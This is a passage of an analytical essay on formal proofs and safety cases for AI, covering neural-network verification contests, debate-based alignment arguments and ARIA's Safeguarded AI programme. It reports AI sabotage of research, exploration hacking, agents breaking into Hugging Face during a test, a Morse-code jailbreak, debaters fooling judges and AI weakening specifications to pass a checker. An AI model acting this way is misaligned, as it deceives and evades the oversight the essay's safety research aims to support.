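Proving one of the seven claims beyond any doubt would help less than one might hope, because the other six would still each need about 99.15 percent confidence. Even one such proof is an optimistic assumption for this fragment, because its claims are about how quickly people notice an attack and act on it.

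The totals are low partly because, under this method, every extra claim that is in any doubt reduces the result. A developer who writes down a hidden assumption therefore appears to have a worse case than one who leaves it out. For the tank, admitting that the gas might warm would have lowered the number while improving the case. Bloomfield and Rushby allow authors to adjust the figures by hand to correct for this, but such adjustments are subjective. The product method also ignores links between claims. If one overworked team is responsible for detecting the attack, revising the safety case and shutting down the model, it might be late with all three.

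The individual probabilities are no more reliable than the total. Barrett and colleagues propose having several language models act as a panel of experts so that other people can reproduce the estimates more easily, but reproducible estimates may still be wrong.

Practitioners are mostly unconvinced by such numbers. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. They most often gained confidence through peer review, checklists and the search for defeaters. By Barrett and colleagues' count, 13 of the 19 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. The interviewees came from the researchers' own professional networks, so the proportions may not hold more widely. Diemert and colleagues also describe a review by Graydon and Holloway, who had little success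 reproducing published examples of these methods and found some of the results implausible.

Even Bloomfield and Rushby, who created Assurance 2.0, do not want a single score for confidence. In *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024), they and their co-authors write that confidence "cannot be reduced to a single attribute or measurement". They look separately at the positive argument, the objections to it and the doubts that remain.

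The numbers are more useful for comparing where to put effort. Barrett and colleagues consider two objections to their fragment: new attacks have gone unnoticed for weeks in the past, and managers under pressure may not follow the shutdown plan. With their illustrative figures, answering the detection objection would raise confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, while answering the one about managers would raise it only to 0.20. This ranking could hold even if all the figures were somewhat wrong. An owner choosing between a proof and a better model can use the two-part bound in the same way.

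Barrett and colleagues recommend a diagram for the people who decide whether to release a model, with separate entries for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the estimated confidence. A checked proof would improve the entry for evidence, but readers could still see at a glance whether experts disagreed about the world model behind the proof.

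## Whether proofs can reach a frontier model

A proof strengthens a frontier model's safety case only if the theorem is relevant to the harm the case addresses. A developer could try to prove something about the neural network, about each output before anyone uses it, or about the training method.

### Proofs about the network

The factory's network was easy to check because it has one input, so its graph has few bends. A network with thousands of inputs can have far too many bends to check one by one. Verifiers then use bounds to try to show that no input in an allowed set produces an output in an unsafe set.

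Suppose a network takes a number x between −1 and 1. One neuron outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Another outputs −x if x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, and the verifier has to prove that the total never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron outputs at most 1, so adding these maximums gives a bound of 2, which is too loose. The verifier therefore splits the problem at x = 0. Only one neuron is active in each half, so the total never exceeds 1, which is within the required bound.

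Every neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases to check, so fifty of them could require checking about a million billion. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a formal study of language model verification, notes that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids such growth in the worst case. Verifiers for large networks therefore tend to be sound but incomplete, meaning that they should never approve a false claim but often fail to reach an answer.

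*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results from the field's annual contest. The main track had 3,373 problems. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. That share depends heavily on which problems people submitted, and almost a third of them came from one set about networks with about 4,000 parameters (the numbers that a network learns). But each tool had only one rented machine and often a minute or two per problem, so a developer with more computing power could probably do better.

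The contest's problems vary widely in size and in what the tools try to prove:

| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Slightly changing some or all of the pixels does not change the label |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing each colour value by at most 1/255 does not change the label |
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | Ten rules about which turn to advise in which situation |
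| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | A system that starts in an approved state stays in approved states, all within its safety limits |
| A controller for a simulated drone | 275 | The drone returns to stable flight from a given region |

The drone and the safety certificates are the closest to GS AI because their proofs include a model of how the controlled system moves, but their networks are by far the smallest. The property proved for the largest network has little to do with harm.

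Frontier language models are transformers, which are hard to verify. The contest's two vision transformers have only two or three layers, and their designers simplified them further to make proofs feasible. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes further by applying proofs to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. It certifies how the attention mechanism behaves under tiny input changes, but only in the first two layers. In one test on the second layer, the new method certified 47.9 percent of cases, compared with 0.2 percent for an established method. A model with a trillion parameters would be about 8,000 times as large as GPT-2.

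*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that verifying individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. But most of these properties would be of limited use in a safety case. A robustness proof shows that a network treats similar inputs alike. If a model answers a request with bomb-making instructions, a robustness proof would show that it also gives them when the request is slightly varied. Such a proof also would not have caught the system that gave the instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, because a Morse message is not a slight variation on an English one.

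The contest's language problems have the same limitation. Their designers took sentences from a collection of medical queries and a collection of questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. They generated rephrasings of each sentence, turned them into lists of 30 numbers and drew a box around the results. The tools had to prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the right label. The classifier could serve as a filter for a larger system, but a new rephrasing might fall outside the box. The proof also does not cover the separate language model that turns sentences into numbers.

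*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to prove a bound on the probability that a language model produces a rare unsafe output. A regulator would find such a bound more useful than a robustness proof. The developer would still have to define "unsafe" precisely enough for the calculation and show that the prompts the bound covers resemble those people will send.

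The verifiers are also part of the trusted base. Ladner and colleagues list eight of the 13 tools as having given at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a counterexample. One tool did so 955 times, partly because of a late bug, and the winning tool did so once. If two tools disagree, the organisers accept the claimed proof unless the other tool produces a valid counterexample, so a wrong proof can pass if no tool finds a counterexample. Some problem sets guard against this with hidden counterexamples or answers known in advance. The tools do not yet have to produce certificates that a small checker could confirm, though the organisers want to require them eventually. Certificates would be especially useful for the second-place tool, which researchers built in two months with Claude Code.

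### Proofs about each output

A theorem about a network has to cover every input in some set. If f is the network and P is the property that its answers should have, the verifier has to show:

for every allowed input x, P(x, f(x))

Someone who has already received an answer y to a particular question x needs much less:

P(x, y)

The network f does not appear in the second statement. If an AI system gives 89 and 97 as the factors of 8,633, anyone can check the answer with one multiplication. The check takes the same effort whether the system has a thousand parameters or a trillion, and whether or not it is honest.

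The proofs about lean-zip, the compression library that Claude Code helped write, work this way. They are about the library's code, so nobody had to analyse Claude to trust them. When an answer is harder to check than a multiplication, the developer can ask the AI system for a proof with it and reject the answer if the proof fails. ARIA's planned gatekeeper would use this approach.

Programs are the most obvious candidates for proof because engineers have long written formal specifications for them. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports on the 15th annual contest for tools that verify software. Some entrants are validators, which check the records, or certificates, that other tools produce to support their results. Software verification is therefore ahead of neural-network verification in the use of certificates.

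Control policies are another good candidate, and the small size of verifiable networks matters less for them. Suppose the factory asks a frontier model to design a better controller for its tank. The frontier model might have a trillion parameters and the controller only 300. A verifier can check the controller against a model of the tank without proving anything about the frontier model. The proof would still depend on the model of the tank, just as the drone proof in the contest depends on a small neural network trained to approximate the physics of flight.

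Open-ended advice is much harder to prove safe. If the factory's owner asks whether to dismiss the night watchman, no formula defines a safe answer, and any harm depends on what the owner does next. Dalrymple and colleagues raised the same difficulty about chatbots.

An output can meet a clear specification and still be harmful. For example, a program that attacks a power station can be proved to do what its user wanted. The proof makes the program more dangerous, because the attacker knows it will work. To be useful in a safety case, a specification has to cover what the output must not do as well as what it should do.

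Checking outputs also protects only against harm done through those outputs. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so while working on a test, before they submitted anything. A developer who relies on proofs about outputs therefore needs separate evidence that the AI system cannot act except through the outputs being checked. That evidence will mostly come from security engineering and attempts to break out.

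### A safety case based on a training method

A developer who wants to use a model for questions whose answers can't be checked could try to show that training made the model honest. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), most of them then at AISI, outline such a safety case in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Its central evidence is theory about training, whereas earlier sketches relied mainly on test results.

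In a debate, one AI system defends an answer and another looks for flaws in it. The debaters narrow their disagreement to one small point, which a human can judge even if the original question was too hard. Training rewards the winner. If honest answers win, training should make the systems more honest.

The sketch describes a hypothetical AI company that uses a slightly superhuman model for AI research. One copy answers the staff's questions but cannot run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection, where it can use the computers as it likes. It runs for perhaps 12 hours, does work that would take people one to two weeks, and sends out a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main worry is that this copy might sabotage the research, for example by inventing results.

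The argument that the second copy is safe has four main claims:

| Claim | Proposed support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play | A proof that efficient players exist, training records, and evidence that the models have not avoided good strategies | Nobody knows how to get robust evidence of the last kind |
| Debaters who play that well are rarely wrong | A proof about the rules of debate, plus experiments with human judges | There is no evidence yet that small errors in the debate leave the answers correct |
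| The error rate stays low in use | The company keeps training the model through debate while using it | The argument fails if even a few errors could do great harm |
| The remaining errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome | Analysis of how sabotage could happen, and a calculation of how many bad actions the model could take | Capabilities may improve, and runs may find ways to coordinate |

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, applies mainly to the second claim. Ideally, debaters would follow up every argument and counterargument, and a human would assess each one. That would take far too long, so the proof has to show that a short debate between good players gives nearly the same answers. A separate argument has to show that the long debate's answers would be right, because some truths may be hard to defend step by step. The sketch gives the example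 of a researcher's sense of which ideas are promising.

Experiments have to show that human judges do not make systematic mistakes. In practice another AI model would imitate the judges, and it might deliberately misrepresent them. Buhl and colleagues suggest ruling this out with an inability argument, based on tests of the model's capacity for deception. A safety case built around a theorem would therefore have all the weaknesses of those tests.

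The first claim has the largest gap. A model might never try a strategy during training, so that training does not reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. They believe it is the main way training could settle on the wrong behaviour, but they describe that belief as "mostly a hunch" and leave the evidence for it blank.

The fourth claim allows the model some bad actions, as long as sabotage would require many of them in the same run. Suppose, with invented figures, that each run has 1,000 actions, that one action in 1,000 is bad on average, and that sabotage takes ten bad actions. If bad actions occur independently, a run has about a one in nine million chance of containing ten or more. But a model that took exactly ten bad actions in every tenth run, and none in the others, would have the same average rate and could complete the sabotage in one run out of ten. The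 developer therefore needs to know how bad actions cluster, which the average rate doesn't show. Clusters that a model had arranged on purpose would be hard to find by testing.

Buhl and colleagues call their argument an asymptotic guarantee because it depends on training getting close to an ideal result, much as some verifiers on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale depend on running for long enough. They conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques" and that developers need much better techniques before relying on it. They still see value in combining it with independent evidence, such as tests of behaviour or studies of the model's internals.

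### The prover-estimator theorem

The proof in the second claim has to overcome the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into parts so that one part must be false, but neither debater can tell which.

Suppose Alice claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, so he knows that one range contains a factor. But finding that factor could take longer than the age of the universe. Under the older rules, Bob has to pick the range that contains it. He will usually pick wrongly and lose, even though he is right that Alice's claim is false.

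Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, now only has to assign probabilities to them. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that part. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimate.

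In the example, Bob can say that exactly one range contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be it. Each range then has a 90 percent chance of being free of factors, but there is no chance that all ten are. If Alice picks a range at random and says that 90 percent is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the tenth time. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9, which is zero. She could do better only if she knew something about where the factor is, which she doesn't.

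The theorem requires two conditions for honest arguments to win. The first is provability, meaning the AI system can correctly answer every smaller question the argument might lead to. The second is stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each of its parts has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. A chain of ten steps that must all hold has a ρ of 10, because a 1 percent chance of error in each step can add up to a 10 percent chance of error in the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. The claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4, since many studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority.

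Let d be the number of times the debate can go down a level, and let s be 1/ρ^(d+1). The theorem has two parts:

- If both conditions hold, an honest Alice can earn an average of at least s, whatever Bob does.
- For any strategy that Alice uses, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to at most s × P(correct) + η, where P(correct) is how often her answers are right and η is a margin that shrinks as Bob uses more computation.

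Suppose training produces an Alice who earns at least s against such a Bob. Then s is at most s × P(correct) + η, and rearranging gives:

P(correct) ≥ 1 − η/s

If η is 1 percent of s, Alice is right at least 99 percent of the time. A further theorem guarantees that, for the same margin, she is right more than 95 percent of the time even if the players only come close to their best strategies.

The second part of the theorem does not need either condition. If an argument is unstable, Bob can still stop Alice from gaining from a false claim, but she may also fail to win with a true one. Instability therefore makes debate less useful but not less safe.

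The figures in the theorem suggest that it would be hard to use in practice. If ρ is 4 and d is 5, s is 1/4,096, while a single last round can be worth up to one point, so trainers would have to detect a very small difference in average payoff. Bob's computation also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each step. That factor is 64 for two parts and over a billion for ten. These factors give upper limits on Bob's computation, so a real Bob might need less.

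The theorem also needed a correction. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that an earlier version contained an error in the main result because of how it defined stability, and that three of them found and fixed it. Checking the proof by machine would have exposed the error, since the original statement did not follow from its definitions. A regulator relying on a theorem like this one would be sensible to ask for a machine-checked proof.

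### Tests of debate

A proof that a good Bob exists does not show that training will find him. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried prover-estimator debate with trained models and got poor results. Some provers learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator. In other cases, both sides settled into play that gave no information about the right answer. These results don't contradict the theorem, but they are evidence against the sketch's first claim, that training brings the debaters close to their best play. This is one study, and better training methods or larger models might do better.

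Other forms of debate have produced more encouraging results. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with a single model that advises the judge unopposed. On code, logic and mathematics, debate helped a weaker model judge stronger ones, provided the judge was above a certain level of capability. This is progress, because Buhl and colleagues had found evidence in 2025 that debate helps mainly when the debaters have information that the judge lacks.

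In *debate with self play best of n optimization*, researchers had models make several attempts at each move and kept the best, instead of training them, which would take more compute. Choosing from ten attempts raised accuracy by 20 to 40 percent. It also sometimes led models to win by fooling the judge, though longer debates were more resistant to this.

Both sets of experiments used tasks with known answers, because researchers could not otherwise measure accuracy. But developers are most likely to be able to check the output of such tasks directly. Debate would be most useful for tasks whose output nobody can check, and good results on mathematics may not carry over to questions about which research to trust.

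### Which target comes nearest to a guarantee

Proofs about outputs come closest to working for a frontier model. They cover what will affect the world, they can include a model of that world, and they don't become harder to check as the AI system gets larger. Their main limitation is that, for most uses of a frontier model, no one can specify what the output must satisfy.

| Target | What a proof can establish | What evaluation still has to support |
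|---|---|---|
| The network | A small change to an input leaves the output within bounds, mostly in networks far smaller than frontier models | Almost everything about harm, including what the model does with unfamiliar requests |
| Each output | This program or controller meets its specification in the model | The specification and world model are right, and the AI system cannot act without passing the check |
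| The training method | Honest answers win under ideal play and stated conditions | Training reached that play, the judges are reliable, and errors do not cluster |

A proof about training would be the most valuable if every condition held, because it could cover questions that have no formal specification. At present, it depends on tests at so many points that it is more a reason to expect honesty than a guarantee. Verifying the network itself is most useful for a small network, such as one that a frontier model might design for a single task.

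A developer can also combine proofs about outputs with debate. In the imagined data centre, the model could supply proofs for its programs and mathematics, and debate could cover the conclusions it draws from its experiments. Fewer of the company's decisions would then depend on whether training had made the model honest.

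## What ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme shows

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is the closest so far to a practical test of whether GS AI can serve as a whole safety case. It began in 2024 with a plan to use frontier AI only through a gatekeeper that requires proofs. ARIA has since cancelled the parts that would have tested this plan most directly. Readers can still learn a good deal about how proofs and safety cases fit together from ARIA's reasons and from how it now judges the teams it funds.

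### The 2024 plan

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis that launched the programme, proposed a workflow with three jobs for AI:

1. AI systems help human experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, along with specifications of safety and of success at the task.
2. AI systems search for proofs that a controller meets the safety specification in that model. They record each proof as a certificate for a formally verified checker.
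3. A training process turns a powerful general model into a specialised neural network that is easy to verify.

Operators would use only the networks that pass. ARIA divided the programme into three areas, each meant to answer an objection. The first would build languages and software for models, specifications and certificates, to answer the objection that nobody can formally specify real-world safety. The machine-learning area would show that a system trained to meet such a specification can compete with ordinary AI. The applications area would show that organisations would use such a system.

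The plan contained much of a safety case. Dalrymple wanted teams of people to audit the world models, and groups of stakeholders to discuss acceptable risks and decide whether each deployment should go ahead. A backup controller would take over when verification failed. He would accept verifiers from levels 7 to 9 of the 2024 paper's scale, so some guarantees might have held only as computation grew without limit. He also planned to help AISI analyse "safety cases" for Safeguarded AI, so he evidently expected such systems to need them.

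Dalrymple hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade governments and companies to use powerful AI only in this way. He compared their choice to a game whose outcome depends on how many years the cautious route takes and what share of unconstrained AI's value it yields along the way. He put the perception in 2024 at about 30 years and 3 percent, which gives nobody a reason to cooperate. If a successful programme changed the perception to about 13 years and 6 percent, the game would become a stag hunt, in which each player does best by cooperating as long as the others do too. These figures are illustrative, and the argument works only if the players believe them.

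He wanted to try the approach first on problems that scientists already broadly understand and can measure, where small differences in the starting conditions do not make predictions unreliable. Ideally, the only difficulty would be the number of components. A proof adds the most confidence under these conditions, because people have little doubt about the world model but a lot about how a controller will behave. But a success on such a problem would not have shown that the approach works where the science is unsettled.

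### From a model of the grid to a certificate

Balancing an electricity grid was one of Dalrymple's examples. The version below is invented and much simpler than a real grid, but it follows the steps of his workflow.

The British grid runs at a frequency of 50 hertz. The frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. Let x(t) be the gap between the actual frequency and 50 hertz at second t. A neural network controls a bank of batteries, which change the frequency by u(t) over the next second. Everything else that happens to supply and demand changes it by w(t):

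x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

The engineers and their AI assistants conclude from past records that w(t) is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01 hertz, independently in each second. They require the chance of the gap reaching 0.5 hertz at any time in the next hour to be at most 1 percent.

The verifier first shows that the network always removes at least half of any gap smaller than 0.5 hertz. It can do this by checking the bends in the network's graph, as it did for the tank. It then has to deal with an hour of random disturbances. For this, an AI system looks for a formula V(x) that gives every state of the grid a danger score. The score must never be negative, and it must be at least 1 whenever the gap is 0.5 hertz or more. If the expected score rises by at most c per second, a standard theorem gives:

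P(the gap reaches 0.5 hertz within n seconds) ≤ V(x(0)) + n × c

Suppose the AI system first tries V(x) = 4x². The expected score can rise by up to 4 × 0.01², or 0.0004, per second. If the grid starts at exactly 50 hertz, the bound for an hour is 3,600 × 0.0004, or 1.44, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The AI system then tries V(x) = 16x⁴. With this function, the expected score rises by at most about 0.0000006 per second, and the bound is about 0.2 percent, which meets the specification.

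Both attempts use the same grid and network, and only the certificate has improved. The AI system may have to try thousands of formulas, but the checker needs only a little algebra to confirm the one that works. ARIA has funded research on this kind of certificate. Its August 2026 list of the programme's 22 theory projects, *Safeguarded AI*, includes one at the University of Birmingham on supermartingale certificates, the technical name for scores that are not expected to rise.

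People still have to audit the model. A normal distribution with such a small spread makes a sudden large disturbance practically impossible in the model. If lightning disconnects two power stations at once, w(t) might be −0.6, and the frequency would leave its limits within a second. The checker could not detect this problem, because the certificate would still be correct for the model, but an engineer who has worked through such a storm would probably notice it.

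The specification also needs an audit. Dalrymple suggested limiting the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Under this standard, a blackout that lightning would have caused anyway does not count against the controller. This is fair to the controller's designers, but a regulator who wants fewer blackouts overall would need a further claim, with its own evidence.

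### What changed in 2025 and 2026

ARIA funded nine teams in the applications area in April 2025, two of them led by Oxford researchers, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA planned to choose two to four application areas by July 2026 and to have products or pilot projects running by the end of 2027.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals published that June, offered a single non-profit organisation all of the £18 million planned for the machine-learning area. The winner would keep frontier AI contained in a secure facility and use it to produce narrower applications with mathematical guarantees.

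ARIA stopped the selection before choosing anyone. Dalrymple explained why in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025). Every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities ARIA was about to pay for would soon arrive anyway. He also thought ARIA would more likely than not have picked none of the applicants. ARIA decided to spend more on the tools instead.

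ARIA then dropped the second phase of the programme's applications area, which would have put certified controllers into physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page as of December 2026, explains that fast progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper protects people only from AI placed behind it. If anyone can obtain a dangerous model and run it without a gatekeeper, potential victims need better defences.

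The nine teams from the first phase could finish their work. ARIA's page describes the results of one project, SAILS, a study of pharmaceutical supply chains led by the start-up HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified the most promising uses for Safeguarded AI. It is now working with industrial partners. The page mentions no certified controller, but the first phase was only meant to gather requirements and draft models. The results provide modest evidence that experts and modellers can describe such a system together, but they don't yet provide any on whether a proof would make it safer.

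By May 2026 Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, and Dalrymple had become a technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis published that month, Ammann adds a political reason for the changes: a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

That month ARIA also invited bids for £20 million to build software with proven security properties. By December it had committed £22 million to eight projects. According to ARIA, they range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's funding page for the programme, gives no results for them yet and shows that the programme was still accepting new proposals in December.

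The choice of cybersecurity now looks reasonable. On 22 October, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, according to *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in The Straits Times.

ARIA changed course because AI progress was faster than expected and cooperation looked less likely. No attempt at proof had failed before the cancellations. They left two of the original objections unanswered, because nobody in the programme has had the chance to show that a certified controller can compete with an ordinary one or that an organisation would adopt it. The idea that a proof could supply most of the safety case for an AI system in the physical world remains untested.

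### Why software suits proof

A program is a formal object because the rules of its programming language give its text an exact meaning. A verifier can therefore check the program itself, whereas to check a grid it needs a model built from measurements.

*Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA's call for proposals of 20 May, makes a similar point about "pure cyber" attacks, which consist only of sending bits through wires. Such an attacker succeeds by finding an input that makes the program do something its designers did not intend. If engineers can specify everything the program may do and prove that it does nothing else, no such input exists.

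Software also gives faster feedback. ARIA's teams work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a component, one week for an independent red team to attack it, and one week to review the results and choose the next target. A team modelling a power grid might have to wait years to learn whether its model allows for rare storms.

However, the advantage is smaller than it first appears, because ARIA's definition of pure cyber excludes deceiving staff, setting a system up badly, tampering with suppliers, and physical leaks such as a chip's power use. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for only 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks. An attacker who can no longer break the software may instead phone an employee and ask for the password. ARIA accepts that these other routes need separate defences, and argues that defenders could concentrate on them if proofs ruled out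 pure cyber attacks.

Even a program runs on a physical chip, whose instructions manufacturers usually describe in ambiguous prose manuals hundreds of pages long. ARIA wants to extend proofs downwards from the source code to the compiled program, then to the chip's instructions and finally to the hardware design. Each step proves something people previously had to assume, so verified software could in this respect approach a limit, with a trusted base that keeps shrinking.

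A proof would not replace the whole safety case, because people would still have to decide what the program should do. One of ARIA's example projects is software that controls which devices may connect to one another on a private network. The proof would show that only authorised devices can connect, but it would assume that only the right devices have been registered. If a clerk registers a thief's laptop by mistake, the thief can connect even though the theorem still holds.

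### Evidence for a safety case or a replacement for one

Ammann writes that as proofs cover more, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". People therefore have to understand and audit these carefully, and the programme is developing tools to help them find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

This is close to the sceptics' claim that proofs move the uncertainty, and the disagreement is mostly about how much that helps. It helps a lot if the specification is short and the people who know the system can read it. A security engineer can argue about a page of rules for a login server much more easily than about 10,000 lines of code. Auditors gain much less if the specification and world model are as long and obscure as the system itself.

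Ammann also expects other organisations to rely on these proofs, and gives the example of "a regulator accepting a vendor's safety case". The regulator would need good reason to believe that the proof is about the version of the product on sale. The vendor might also want to protect its secrets, and Ammann mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone demonstrate that a statement is true without revealing why. In this example, the proof is part of what makes the safety case acceptable to the regulator.

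ARIA applies the same idea to its own teams. It says it will judge each cybersecurity project by "the overall strength of the assurance case" and the component's value for resilience. Only one of its nine listed criteria concerns the strength of the formal claim. Others cover the completeness of the specification, the realism of the threat model, the clarity of the remaining assumptions, and how well the component withstands attack.

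The red team likewise has to attack the whole assurance case. ARIA explains that a specification may be incomplete, a threat model may omit a real route of attack, and the trusted base may include assumptions that fail in use. It is therefore paying £2 million to £3 million for people to look for defeaters that no proof would reveal. The team has only one week per cycle, whereas the HACMS attackers had six, but it can watch the builders throughout and use AI to search for weaknesses. A component that withstands the week's attacks has passed a useful test but could still have a subtle gap in its specification.

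The call describes several possible projects in enough detail to show how the work would divide:

| Example target | What the proof would establish | What other evidence has to support |
|---|---|---|
| A server for remote logins | No message from the network can corrupt its memory or open a session without a valid login | The encryption functions and the operating system work correctly |
| The output path of an AI system | Every output goes through all the approved checks in the right order | The checks themselves catch harmful outputs |
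| A runtime environment for AI agents | An agent can use only the tools, files and connections it has permission for | Those permissions are safe to give |
| A proof checker | Any theorem it accepts follows from the axioms | The formal definition of the logic is the intended one |

The second and third targets would fill a gap in safety cases for frontier models. A developer who relies on checking outputs could prove that no route in the software bypasses the checks. This proof would support the safety case much more strongly than failed attempts to break out, and it would not depend on how the model behaves in tests. ARIA's design for agents assumes that an attacker may already control the agent.

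But ARIA calls the claim about outputs structural rather than semantic, meaning that every output is checked but some checks may be wrong. A developer who proves that every message passes through a filter still needs tests to show that the filter works, so the safety case combines a proof with an evaluation.

For now, the programme supplies evidence for safety cases. An advocate of the stronger view could reply that ARIA has adapted to a market where proofs are new, and that a mature gatekeeper would leave less for the rest of the case to establish. It may reduce that work, but even the original plan, which was far more ambitious, relied on people to audit the model and agree on the specification. A regulator would therefore still have had questions that the certificate did not cover.

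### What cheaper proofs change

Proofs about software have been rare mainly because they take so much work. ARIA says that verifying seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. Fisher and colleagues give eleven person-years for the proof, and ARIA's figure may be higher because it counts more of the preparation. Ammann says in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that nobody could protect a power grid at that pace.

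AI is quickly changing how much work formal verification takes. ARIA cites a 2025 benmark in which ordinary language models had to write programs to meet 12,504 formal specifications and prove the programs correct. They succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44 percent in Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and 27 percent in Lean. Newer models would probably do better. ARIA says that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", because a small checking program can confirm each result.

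The models in that benchmark started from existing specifications, so the results show that finding proofs is getting faster. The rest of the work limits how much time this can save. Suppose, with invented figures, that a project takes 80 days to find a proof and 20 days to write and review the specification. If AI finds the proof ten times faster, the project takes 28 days, and the specification accounts for 71 percent of them. Even if finding the proof takes no time at all, the project is only five times faster. Any further savings have to come from the specification, which is the most dangerous part to rush.

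However, proofs that are easy to produce can also improve a specification. A team can prove the software again after every update, so the guarantee stays current. It can check whether the specification implies consequences that users would expect, and investigate if it doesn't. Fonseca and colleagues' negative testing also becomes practical, in which a tool deliberately damages the program and may have to repeat the verification thousands of times.

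AI could produce formal claims faster than people can review them. Dalrymple points out that a trusted proof checker is harder for an AI system to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. This applies when someone else has fixed the specification. But an AI system that also helps write the specification can succeed by making it too weak, because the checker will accept a correct proof of a claim that guarantees almost nothing.

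Ammann accepts that how much AI can contribute depends on how aligned and reliable it is. A developer still has to trust the people and systems that decided what to prove. If an AI assistant drafted most of the specification, a reviewer will want to know how often its drafts omit something important, and the developer can find that out only by testing the assistant.
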